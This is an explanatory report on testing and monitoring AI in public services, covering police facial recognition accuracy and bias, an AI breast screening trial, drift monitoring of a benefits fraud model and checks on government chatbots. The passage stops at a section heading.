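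| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate, 178,000 photographs | Expected rate, 10,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | Below 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0.00% | Below 0.004% |

The last column is based on how the chance of a false match grows with the length of the watchlist, since the software compares each face with every photograph on it. If each comparison has a tiny chance *q* of a false match, the chance of at least one false match among *N* photographs is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about *Nq*. A list one-tenth as long therefore produces about one-tenth as many false alerts. Recall hardly changes, because the software still has to recognise the same person from the same photograph.

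NPL also loosened the settings for detecting faces in the London video, which raised recall at a threshold of 0.60 to 89% and the false positive rate to 0.30%. With 10,000 photographs, that is about one false alert for every 6,000 people. On the busiest day, when an estimated 38,000 people walked towards the cameras, the police could have expected about six false alerts. If ten people on the watchlist had also walked past, the system would have found about nine, and around 60% of its alerts would have been right. If only one person on the watchlist had walked past, about one in eight alerts would have been right.

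Mansfield's results include effects that a laboratory test could easily miss. Recall fell from 91% to 85% when the street was crowded. On the most crowded day it was 77% for volunteers shorter than 170 cm and 91% for taller ones, probably because other people blocked the camera's view. In Cardiff, 33-degree heat made the cameras fail, and the replacement recognised far fewer people until NPL adjusted the settings. It did this after seeing the first results and then scored the software on the same footage, so the 89% may be slightly too high.

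### Differences between groups

At a threshold of 0.60, recall was 83% for Black women and 90% for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05), which made it equitable under NPL's criteria. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so a real gap of seven points could easily have failed to reach significance.

False matches became clearly unequal by race at lower thresholds. At a threshold of 0.56, 22 of the 33 volunteers with a false match were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for 29% of the passes. NPL recommended a threshold of 0.60 or above where possible.

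Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that the tests were "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*. Later results support him. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) replayed the 2022 video through a different product for its *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At a threshold of 55 on that product's scale, recall was lowest for White men (86%) and highest for Black men (94%), though the differences between groups were not significant.

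With Corsight, too, Black volunteers received most of the false alerts at low thresholds. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 180,000 photographs, the false positive rate was 2.67% for Black women, 0.52% overall and zero for White volunteers. With 18,000 photographs, Black women would face about one false alert in 370 passes. This exceeds the College of Policing's suggested limit of one in 1,000, so NPL judged the system not equitable at that setting. With 1,800 photographs, the rate drops to about one in 3,700, and NPL judged the system equitable at the same threshold.

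A shorter watchlist reduces the number of people wrongly stopped but leaves the ratio between groups unchanged. The system's fairness then depends on whether one judges it by the number or the ratio. The evidence is also limited, since all 21 false alerts at that threshold came from ten volunteers.

Reusing the video allows a fair comparison between products, but it has turned a field test into a benchmark, because every new product is tested on footage from the same five sunny days in 2022.

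### Searching a police database

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) covers the retrospective software used with the UK's Police National Database. When the person in the picture was in the test database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But if the person isn't in the database, software without a threshold still returns the closest faces, all of them wrong.

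At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match. The rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, and it reached 9.9% for Black women. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed all the false matches, but recall fell unevenly, to 87% for Black people, 91% for White people and 98% for Asian people.

A false match in a retrospective search mainly affects the person wrongly matched in the database, who may become a suspect. NPL estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of the wrong top matches if the pictures police searched with had the same mix of ethnicity and gender as arrests, compared with 37% if the mix were even. NPL correctly concludes that the choice of pictures can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But Black women account for only about 1% of the arrests NPL used,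 so their share of wrong matches would still be about nine times their share of arrests.

The biggest gap in all these tests is that no police officer judged the matches, as one does in practice before acting on an alert. NPL's figures therefore don't measure how often police stop the wrong person, or whether officers catch false matches equally well for every group. The pictures in the retrospective tests were also mostly clear and well posed, so the software will probably do worse on blurred security footage.

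### Breast screening with and without AI

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether using AI could reduce their workload without causing them to miss more cancers. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 or more. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination without AI.

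*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to the two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Random assignment balanced the groups' ages (medians of 53.8 and 53.7) and should also have balanced family history and anything that nobody measured. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study, examined AI in routine screening without random assignment. Such studies have to correct statistically for differences between the groups and can miss some.

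In screening, the recall rate is the share of women called back for more tests. (Recall in statistics is a different measure, which doctors call sensitivity.) *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that among the first 80,033 women, the recall rate was 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false positive. In the full trial, radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a paper by an expert panel.

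Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening has improved, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The researchers also couldn't immediately tell which cancers screening had missed in each group, since doctors don't perform biopsies on women with clear mammograms. This is the selective labels problem again, but much of the missing information emerges over time, because a missed cancer that matters will usually grow and cause symptoms. The trial therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

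There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cases against 93. The researchers used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The AI would pass only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% above the control group's. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI narrowly passed, because the upper end of the interval was below 1.20.

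The margin is a value judgement as well as a statistical choice. Twenty percent of 1.76 per 1,000 is one extra interval cancer for about every 2,800 women screened. The researchers would accept a risk up to that size in exchange for less work and possibly better detection.

The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes a ratio of 1. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 12% reduction. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly √(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15 in this trial. It would have to fall to about 0.046, which requires about 11 times as many cases and therefore about 11 times as many women.

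Sensitivity improved significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, which in the AI group was 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%. If the AI group had found only 5.0 cancers per 1,000, like the control group, but still had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would have been about 76%. More than half of the improvement therefore came from finding extra cancers, and its value depends on how many of them were dangerous. The expert panel is optimistic because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

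MASAI's main weakness is that it took years to test one version of one product at four sites in southwest Sweden, which *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025) lists. The final results appeared in January 2026, almost five years after the first women joined. A hospital that buys a newer version has to decide how far the results apply to it.

### Which design suits which service

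| | User pilot | Volunteers in a crowd | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of ground truth | Experts grade a sample of answers | Testers know who walked past | Later diagnoses |
| Includes the people who use the output? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can show that the service improved? | Not without a comparison group | No | Yes |
| Time needed | Weeks or months | Months | Years, for slow outcomes |
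| Can testers repeat it after an update? | The grading, fairly cheaply | Yes, by replaying the video | Only with a new trial |

A user pilot suits an information chatbot, provided that experts grade the answers and people who know the law try to make it fail before launch. A randomised trial would also be fairly easy. GDS could show the chatbot to half of a page's visitors, give the other half the ordinary search box, and compare how many in each group completed the right form.

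Volunteers whose identities are known are well suited to testing systems that identify people, such as face recognition gates at airports, because the testers can be certain of the right answer. A randomised trial is worth the expense where errors are serious, staff work closely with the AI and the real outcome eventually becomes known. Evidence from one kind of system shouldn't be applied to another. Rystrøm and colleagues found that 41% of the public administration papers they reviewed drew broader conclusions than the systems studied could support.

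Errors in benefit screening can be serious, and staff work closely with the software, but randomised trials are harder to run there. Overpayments may go undetected, so the agency would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged applicants in both groups. Being flagged is also a burden for applicants, whereas a mammogram is a service that women can decline. And officials are supposed to treat similar cases alike, so letting chance decide which applicants a computer screens looks arbitrary.

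The objection about arbitrariness is weaker than it looks, because caseworkers already differ in whom they investigate and the UK's benefits department already uses a random control sample. If nobody knows whether the model's decisions or the caseworkers' are fairer, a lottery gives every applicant the same chance of getting the better method. An agency that can't afford to equip every office at once could also choose at random which offices go first.

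Police use of face recognition is even harder to test. A street camera scans everyone who passes, so police can't assign individuals to a control group and would have to randomise places or days instead. Wanted people may avoid the street with the camera, which could move crime into a nearby control area and make that area look worse. Choosing an outcome to measure is also difficult. Arrests are easy to count, but more arrests could mean either that the system works or that officers are stopping more people.

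Crime would be a better outcome to measure, but detecting a change in it takes a lot of data. Suppose an area has 20 robberies a month and face recognition would prevent two of them. Even if the monthly totals varied only by chance, a trial would need about 75 months of data from areas with cameras and another 75 from areas without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Twelve areas could provide that in just over a year, but real crime varies more than this, so the trial would probably have to be larger. A police force that already moves its cameras around could choose locations at random from a list of suitable ones, as long as it also recorded crime in the places it didn't pick.

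## How automated monitoring detects that a deployed model has changed

After a trial ends, the service has new applicants, new staff and sometimes new rules, so automated oversight keeps measuring the system. Software records what the system does, compares the record with a reference, and raises an alert when the difference passes a set limit. A person or another program then acts on the alert.

In the benefits office, the model flagged 135 of 1,000 applications during testing, or 13.5%. Each night, the software could calculate the share of applications flagged over the past seven days and email the team leader if it rises above 18%.

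Automated monitoring can detect a change only if someone has documented how the model is expected to perform. Auditors in New South Wales told the state's revenue agency to document its "key expectations for accuracy and performance", according to iTnews' *Revenue NSW directed to document its AI risk*. The Australian government's *Statement 37* asks agencies to define the limit that triggers each alert, its severity, who receives it and whether it is sent by text message or email. Australia's national auditor found no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for 14 AI models that the tax office had put into use in 2023 and 2024, according to Accountants Daily's *ANAO releases audit report into ATO's arrangements for AI*. The office was developing a monitoring framework at the time.

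### Six kinds of monitoring

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, divides the field into six categories. The measures below are examples for a benefits office.

| Category | NIST's question | Example measure | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of flagged applications that contain an error | Yes, once staff have recorded the outcomes |
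| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Minutes per week in which the model returns no score | Yes |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of high quality for people? | How often caseworkers overrule a flag | It can count them, but the reasons need interviews |
| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Attempts to open files without permission | Yes, for known kinds of attack |
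| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Share of refused applicants who received reasons | It can check that a letter went out, but not that the reasons were adequate |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Share of eligible people who claim the benefit | Mostly no, because it needs surveys |

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) developed these categories in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* by reviewing 87 papers and holding three online workshops, the largest with 157 people. Two reviewers then sorted comments from the participants and extracts from the papers by theme.

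The report's main finding is that experts agree on the need for monitoring but lack validated methods, trusted standards and even common terms. One participant said it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Human factors came up more often in the workshops than in the papers, which may mean that researchers have neglected them. The report is a survey of opinion and did not test any monitor. It concentrates on generative AI. The statistical tools for predictive models are older, and many come from credit scoring and industrial quality control.

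### What the log has to contain

For a predictive model, a useful log entry contains:

- the case number and the time
- the input values exactly as the model received them
- the version of the model and the threshold in force
- the score, and whether the system flagged the case
- what staff decided, and when
- the true outcome, once somebody knows it

The office needs a record of the exact inputs because staff correct files later. If an applicant's earnings reached the model as zero by mistake, the corrected file would not show what caused a strange score. The version number lets the office see whether a jump in flags began on the day of an update.

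These facts are often stored in different places. The score may be in the scoring software, the decision in the case system, and the overpayment in the debt team's records. Participants in NIST's workshops named this kind of fragmented logging as a barrier. Unless these records share a case number, nobody can work out how often the flags were right.

Sometimes the log has to include information that staff must not see. DWP, the UK's benefits department, doesn't tell employees who review requests for advances whether the model selected a request or it came from the random control sample. This keeps the model's score from influencing their judgement, but the department must record each request's source to compare the two groups.

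### Three reasons why the numbers move

Suppose the share of applicants with no recorded earnings rises from 20% to 35%. A local factory may have closed, leaving more applicants without earnings. Or the nightly transfer from the tax office may have failed, and the software filled the gaps with zeros. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, point out that both causes can produce the same change in the recorded data. A real change in the applicants may call for retraining the model, while a failed transfer needs a repair.

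A third kind of change, which researchers call concept drift, is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The inputs themselves may stay the same. Suppose the government introduces a complicated new rule on counting irregular earnings. The same sorts of people apply, with the same earnings, but more of them now make mistakes on the form. Checks on the inputs alone cannot detect this change.

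Input checks are popular because they don't require outcome data, but Leest and colleagues describe them as only weakly correlated with actual losses in performance. A fault that empties a whole group of columns may hardly affect performance if the model gives them little weight, while a short delay in updating one important column can reduce it a lot.

### Measuring a shift in the inputs

The most common measure of changed inputs in industry is the population stability index (PSI). The office divides an input into bins and compares the share of cases in each bin with the share in a reference period:

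PSI = sum over all bins of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

Here is the calculation for applicants' monthly earnings.

| Earnings | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £500 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| £500 to £1,000 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Over £1,000 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The total is 0.063. When a bin shrinks, its difference and its logarithm are both negative, so their product is positive and losses in one bin cannot cancel gains in another.

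By convention, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and one above 0.25 means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) traces this reading to a proposal by Lewis. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, uses 0.2 as the upper level. Under either convention, the office would get no alert, although the share of applicants in the top band has grown by half.

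Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, shows why a fixed level can mislead. Let *n* be the number of cases in the reference period and *m* the number in the new one. If nothing has changed, the quantity

*nm* / (*n* + *m*) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard curve for how large chance differences tend to be. Its "degrees of freedom" are the number of bins minus one. With three bins, chance alone pushes the quantity above 5.99 only 5% of the time.

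With 100 applications in each period, the example gives 50 × 0.063 = 3.1, so the shift could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each, it gives 500 × 0.063 = 31, which chance would almost never produce. An index of 0.063 is therefore much stronger evidence of a change in a large office than in a small one. An alarm fixed at 0.1 would go off in about 8% of checks on samples of 100 even if nothing had changed, but almost never on samples of 1,000.

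The absence of an alarm can be just as misleading. If earnings had truly shifted as in the table, a test on samples of 100 would detect it only about a third of the time. Ba advises against drawing conclusions from a negative result unless the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting the smallest shift that matters. Very large samples, by contrast, make even trivial shifts statistically significant. With 100,000 cases in each period, an index of 0.00012 is enough. A sensible alert therefore requires a shift that is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

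The index has some practical weaknesses too:

- If a bin is empty in one period, the index is infinite.
- One rare bin can dominate the total, as *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns. A bin that grows from 0.5% of cases to 8% adds 0.21 by itself.
- A change inside a bin has no effect. If everyone who earned £450 now earns £50, the table above stays the same.
- The office usually checks one input at a time, so it can miss a new combination, such as young applicants becoming poorer while older ones become richer.

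The office must also choose how many days of data to pool. A longer window reduces random variation but delays the alarm. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) describes a monitor with a 30-day window and tests it on the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in Massachusetts. When the researchers dated the change from the state of emergency on 10 March 2020, the monitor missed 27 of 479 changed windows. When they moved the start 30 days later, it missed none of 449, because by then the old data had left the window. Most offices have no such known event to test against, and their reference data contain no drift on which they could tune an alarm.

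### Small deviations that add up

A limit on each week's figure catches sudden failures but can miss a slow decline. Control charts, which come from industrial quality control, address this by accumulating evidence over time. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) describes the general form, in which a running statistic triggers an alarm the first time it crosses a control limit.

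One common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each week the software takes the latest figure, subtracts the normal value and a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, it restarts from zero:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's figure − normal value − allowance)

Suppose a large agency normally finds that 70% of its flags are wrong. It sets an allowance of 1 percentage point and a control limit of 10.

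| Week | Wrong flags | Added to total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 72% | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 74% | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 73% | 2 | 8 |
| 5 | 75% | 4 | 12 |

The cumulative alarm goes off in week 5. An alarm set at 76% for any single week would not have gone off. If the agency checks about 620 flags a week, chance alone would set off the cumulative alarm less than once in ten years on average. The original benefits office, with about 31 flags a week, would need a much higher limit and have to wait longer for an alarm.

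A chart like this can detect a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, which the stability index can't, but only once the outcomes are known. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), which develops a cumulative chart for models that developers keep updating, assumes that outcomes are known immediately. But an overpayment may come to light a year later, and a chart based on such outcomes shows how the model performed a year ago.

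### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes are known

An office can use the model's own probabilities to estimate precision before investigations are finished. If the model gives 100 flagged applications an average 30% chance of containing an error, the office should expect about 30 of the flags to be right. If the average falls to 22% the next month, precision has probably fallen too.

Developers first have to calibrate the probabilities, so that about 30% of the cases given a 30% chance of error really contain one. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so developers adjust their probabilities using cases with known answers. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) warn in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* that a single adjustment for all cases can still be badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose a model is right about 95% of 950 sound applications and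 40% of 50 faulty ones, for an overall accuracy of about 92%. An estimate of 92% for every application would be correct on average but would hide that the model misses most of the faulty ones.

Li and colleagues therefore calibrate each class separately and combine several measures of confidence. Their method reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. They tested it on photographs and medical scans, where the main changes came from how people had taken the images, so it's unclear how much it would help with benefit forms.

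A second method reweights old cases whose outcomes are known. If self-employed people now submit half of the faulty forms instead of a tenth, the office gives more weight to their old cases and recalculates recall. In the earlier example, this revealed a drop in recall from 80% to 60%.

Reweighting assumes that the population has changed but that the office still records people's details in the same way. Optimal transport can instead assume that the records have changed but the outcomes have not. It matches current cases to similar old ones and uses the old outcomes as estimates for the current ones. Leest and colleagues tested both methods on a model that predicts which customers will leave a music service. They simulated a change in customers' behaviour, a data fault that set half of the activity records to zero, and both together. The table gives the average error in estimating the model's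 F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

| What changed | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Data fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works well when its assumption holds but does worse than no method when it doesn't. When both changes happened at once, assuming that nothing had changed gave the best of the three estimates. Leest and colleagues propose recording faults in the data pipeline as they happen and then reproducing both kinds of change on old cases with known outcomes. This generally improved the estimates, though only in experiments with faults the researchers had created.

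None of these methods can detect a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. If the new rule on irregular earnings doubles the number of mistakes among otherwise identical applicants, the model's probabilities stay the same and so does the estimate. To detect the change, the office needs some new outcomes quickly. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) limits the number of labels needed by combining estimates under gradual change with targeted requests for new labels. This matters to applicants as well as staff in a benefits office, because each label requires someone to review a person's file.

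### Monitoring by subgroup

An average can stay steady while the model gets worse for one group and better for another. DWP checks the model it uses to detect fraud in benefit advances by comparing groups on two ratios. The first is how likely the model is to refer a group's requests to staff, relative to a comparison group. The second is how likely those referrals are to be correct, again relative to the comparison group. A referral counts as correct if staff then refuse the advance. DWP calls a difference notable if either ratio falls outside 0.80 to 1.25.

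These results cover April 2024 to March 2025. The comparison group is people aged 35 to 44 for the age groups and UK nationals for the last row.

| Group | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25 to 34 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

DWP regards it as a good sign when both ratios move in the same direction, because the model then refers more people from groups in which staff find more fraud. The ratios move in the same direction for the youngest group but in opposite directions for people over 45.

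The two ratios together also show which groups would receive more wrong referrals. Suppose the model refers 20 in every 1,000 people aged 35 to 44, and 30% of those referrals are correct, leaving 14 wrong ones. Among people aged 55 to 65, the model would then refer 56 in every 1,000, of which about 17% would be correct, leaving 46 wrong ones, more than three times as many. Non-UK nationals would face about 2.3 times as many wrong referrals as UK nationals, even though the share of correct referrals is almost the same for both groups.

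The burden on each person is fairly small, since the median delay for referred requests that staff approved was one day. DWP concluded that concerns of discrimination were minimal but decided to retrain the model.

The department could check only one of the nine characteristics protected by UK equality law, age, because too few of the people the model referred had answered DWP's optional equality questions. It has no results for race, sex or disability. The analysis also came out in July 2025, so a fault that began in April 2024 could have gone on for 15 months before the analysis showed it. Software could recalculate the same ratios every week, but it would raise more false alarms because each week would contain far fewer cases.

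### Too many alarms

More checks produce more false alarms. An office that monitors 40 inputs in each of five age groups runs 200 checks a day. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the office gets two false alarms a day on average, or about 730 a year. If 12 real faults occur in the same year and the software catches every one, fewer than 2% of the alerts are real, and staff will soon stop reading them. The monitoring software has the same base-rate problem as the fraud model.

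Ba recommends the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The software calculates a *p*-value for each check, which is the chance of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed. It sorts the *K* values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th value is no greater than

(*k* / *K*) × 0.05

It then raises alerts for the first *k* checks. With 200 checks, a single check triggers an alert only if its *p*-value is 0.00025 or less, but ten checks can trigger alerts together if the tenth-smallest *p*-value is no greater than 0.0025. If the checks are independent, the office gets a false alarm on at most about one in 20 days when nothing has changed. However, monitoring becomes less sensitive, so an isolated shift with a *p*-value of 0.005, which would have triggered an alert at the 1% level, no longer does.

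The office could instead raise an alarm only when a check fails two days in a row. If each day's results were independent, this would cut false alarms from two a day to about one every 50 days. But if each check uses a 30-day window, consecutive daily checks share 29 days of data, so a false alarm today will probably recur tomorrow.

Checking fewer things often helps more than using better statistics. An office can stop monitoring inputs that barely affect the score, and send minor alerts to a weekly list instead of someone's phone. It should be more careful about dropping subgroup checks, because they may be the only way to notice that a small group is being treated badly.

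### What the monitors miss

Drift monitors compare a model with its own past, so a model that was wrong from the start can pass every check. If the benefits model wrongly flagged single parents twice as often as other people at launch and still does, the monitor will show no drift.

A measure can also remain stable when a system achieves little. DWP's model outperforms random checks by about three to one, but DWP told a parliamentary committee that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying around 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. The department paid out 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. It argues that its wider improvements to fraud controls indirectly prevented far more fraud. That may be true, but tracking the three-to-one ratio would not show whether it is.

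Some systems change the outcomes that testers use to judge them. Feng and colleagues discuss a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Suppose it identifies 100 high-risk patients, of whom 40 would return without extra care. Doctors arrange follow-up appointments for all of them, and only 20 return. The model's measured precision is 20%, but it would have been 40% without the appointments. A monitor could raise an alarm over this drop even though it happened because the system is working well, and a model retrained on these records would underestimate the risk to such patients without extra care.

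The bias can also go in the opposite direction when investigators know which files the computer flagged. DWP reduces this risk by hiding the source of each referral. The hospital's cleanest solution is to assign some patients to follow-up at random, whatever their score, but this could withhold help from people who need it. The selective labels problem described earlier also affects monitors that rely on ordinary records.

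Monitoring software can count only the outcomes that are recorded. A person who gives up on a claim after a confusing letter has no outcome in the log, and a family that falls behind on rent during a review appears only as a case that closed correctly. *Statement 38* of the same Australian standard asks agencies to offer channels for complaints, to consider making some of them anonymous, and to check whether certain groups are not using the system at all. An office can partly automate that check by comparing its applicants with census figures for the area. The complaint channels depend on people knowing that they can complain and having the energy to do it.

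### Detailed logs and privacy

The log that this monitoring depends on is a privacy risk because it can contain a second copy of people's earnings, illnesses and family circumstances, along with a score that marks some of them as possible fraudsters. Removing names helps only partly. Rao and colleagues cite research on AI agents which found that timestamps and activity details can help someone identify a user even when the record doesn't name them. In a small town, "self-employed, aged 62, applied on 3 March" may be enough to identify an applicant.

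Monitors differ in how much detail they need. The stability index needs only the number of cases in each bin, so the office could calculate it every night and keep nothing else. A control chart based on outcomes needs a record of each case until the outcome is known, which may take a year. Checks for discrimination need the most sensitive facts, such as ethnicity and disability, and many people choose not to give them to a benefits office.

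A reasonable compromise is to keep full records for a limited time, restrict who can open them, and then delete everything but the totals. The Australian standard calls for restricted access and the ability to delete data completely. Even totals can identify a person if they show a count of one in a small group.

Deletion also limits which questions the agency can answer later. Suppose a charity reports after two years that the model seems to flag carers unfairly. If the agency kept only totals by age and earnings, it can't check the claim and has to start collecting evidence again while the model continues to run. Keeping a small random sample of full records for longer, under stricter access rules, can reduce that loss. However, a sample of 2,000 cases might include only a few dozen carers, which is enough to confirm a very large disparity but not a moderate one.

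## Automated checks on chatbots and AI agents

A control chart can track the benefits model because the model produces a number, but a chatbot produces sentences. Software can't tell from "You have a month to report a new job" alone whether the real deadline is a month or ten days. Two correct answers can share almost no words, and a wrong answer can differ from a correct one by a single digit. Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, a paper from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), note that free text lacks the clear ground truth of a multiple-choice test. An agency can still count how often its chatbot declines to reply, but it needs people, or software that can interpret text, to check what the answers say.

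### One question, from filter to log

Someone might type into a benefits chatbot, "started cleaning job 12 hrs a wk, do i lose my housing money? my number is QQ123456C".

1. An input filter reads the message first. It removes the National Insurance number. It would also block abuse or a prompt injection, which is text that tries to override the chatbot's instructions.
2. Search software retrieves the passages of official guidance closest in meaning to the question, perhaps one on housing support and one on reporting new earnings.
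3. The language model writes an answer from those passages.
4. An output filter checks the answer for abusive text, personal data and statements that the passages don't support. A simple rule can check that every amount and date in the answer also appears in the passages.
5. The system logs the cleaned question, the passages, the answer, the filters' results, and the versions of the model, its instructions and the guidance.
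6. Later, a person or a second language model grades a sample of the logged answers.

If the search software retrieves last year's page, the answer will contain last year's income limit. The output filter will pass it because the figure matches the passage, so only a grader who knows the current rules will notice the error. The log then shows which passage the software retrieved. If that passage was wrong, the search or the guidance needs repair, but if it was right, the model probably caused the error.

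### How well filters work

GovTech runs a filter service called Sentinel for Singapore's public agencies. According to GovTech, it checks for toxic language, prompt injection, personal data and invented statements, and each agency can adjust the thresholds. GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development* reports that agencies can also use approved commercial models through a shared platform with Sentinel built in. GovTech's product page, *Sentinel*, labels the service a proof of concept.

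One of GovTech's filters, LionGuard 2, has published test results. It looks for harmful text, including text in Singlish, the local mixture of English, Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, compared it with commercial and open filters. These are F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Filter | Singlish | Tamil |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 88.1 | 66.6 |
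| Azure AI Content Safety | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 7.4 |
| Google Model Armor | 62.5 | 73.4 |
| LlamaGuard 4 12B | 60.6 | 73.0 |

The developers tested their own product against their own definitions of harm, which probably raised its scores. Still, the differences are large, and local data seems to explain most of them. The same design averaged 80.3 when trained only on Singaporean comments and 45.3 when trained only on public English datasets. A filter that works well in English may give Tamil speakers much weaker protection, so an agency should test it in every language its users write in.

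A filter with a good F1 score can also block many ordinary people. If 50 of 10,000 daily messages are harmful, a filter that catches 90% of them and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 45 harmful messages and about 100 legitimate ones. Some of the legitimate messages will come from people in trouble, such as an applicant who mentions suicidal thoughts or a violent partner. Passing such messages to trained staff is safer than returning an error.

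None of this tests whether the advice is right. LionGuard would happily pass a polite answer with the wrong income limit.

### Letting a model grade the answers

Experts can grade a few hundred answers a month, but a busy chatbot gives thousands a day. Agencies therefore use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. The UK's Government Digital Service used one alongside its experts for GOV.UK Chat.

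The judge needs grading instructions that two people would apply in the same way. "Is this answer good?" is too vague. A much better instruction is "Mark the answer wrong if it states an incorrect amount, deadline or condition, or omits a condition that would change what the user should do." The judge also needs the current official text so that it doesn't rely on memory.

Next, the agency draws a random sample from the log. If it grades only answers that users complained about, it will miss the plausible mistakes that nobody noticed.

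Finally, it calibrates the judge. Experts grade some answers without seeing the judge's marks, and the agency compares the two. It needs two figures:

- **Sensitivity**, or recall, is here the share of wrong answers that the judge flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of acceptable answers that the judge passes.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The share of answers that a judge flags is usually different from the share that are wrong. If *e* is the true error rate, the judge flags some of the wrong answers and, by mistake, some of the acceptable ones:

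flagged rate = *e* × sensitivity + (1 − *e*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *e* gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening and which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to model judges:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of answers, the true error rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03/0.65, or about 4.6%.

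Among 10,000 answers, about 462 are wrong. The judge catches 323 of them and misses 139. It also flags 477 of the 9,538 acceptable answers. About 60% of its 800 flags are mistaken, so an agency that automatically withdrew every flagged answer would mostly withdraw acceptable ones.

With this judge, the flagged rate is higher than the true error rate when fewer than about 14% of answers are wrong, and lower when more are. A chatbot that got 30% of its answers wrong would have a flagged rate of 24.5%. If the flagged rate drops below 5%, the formula gives a negative error rate, which usually means the calibration no longer fits.

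### How precise the estimate is

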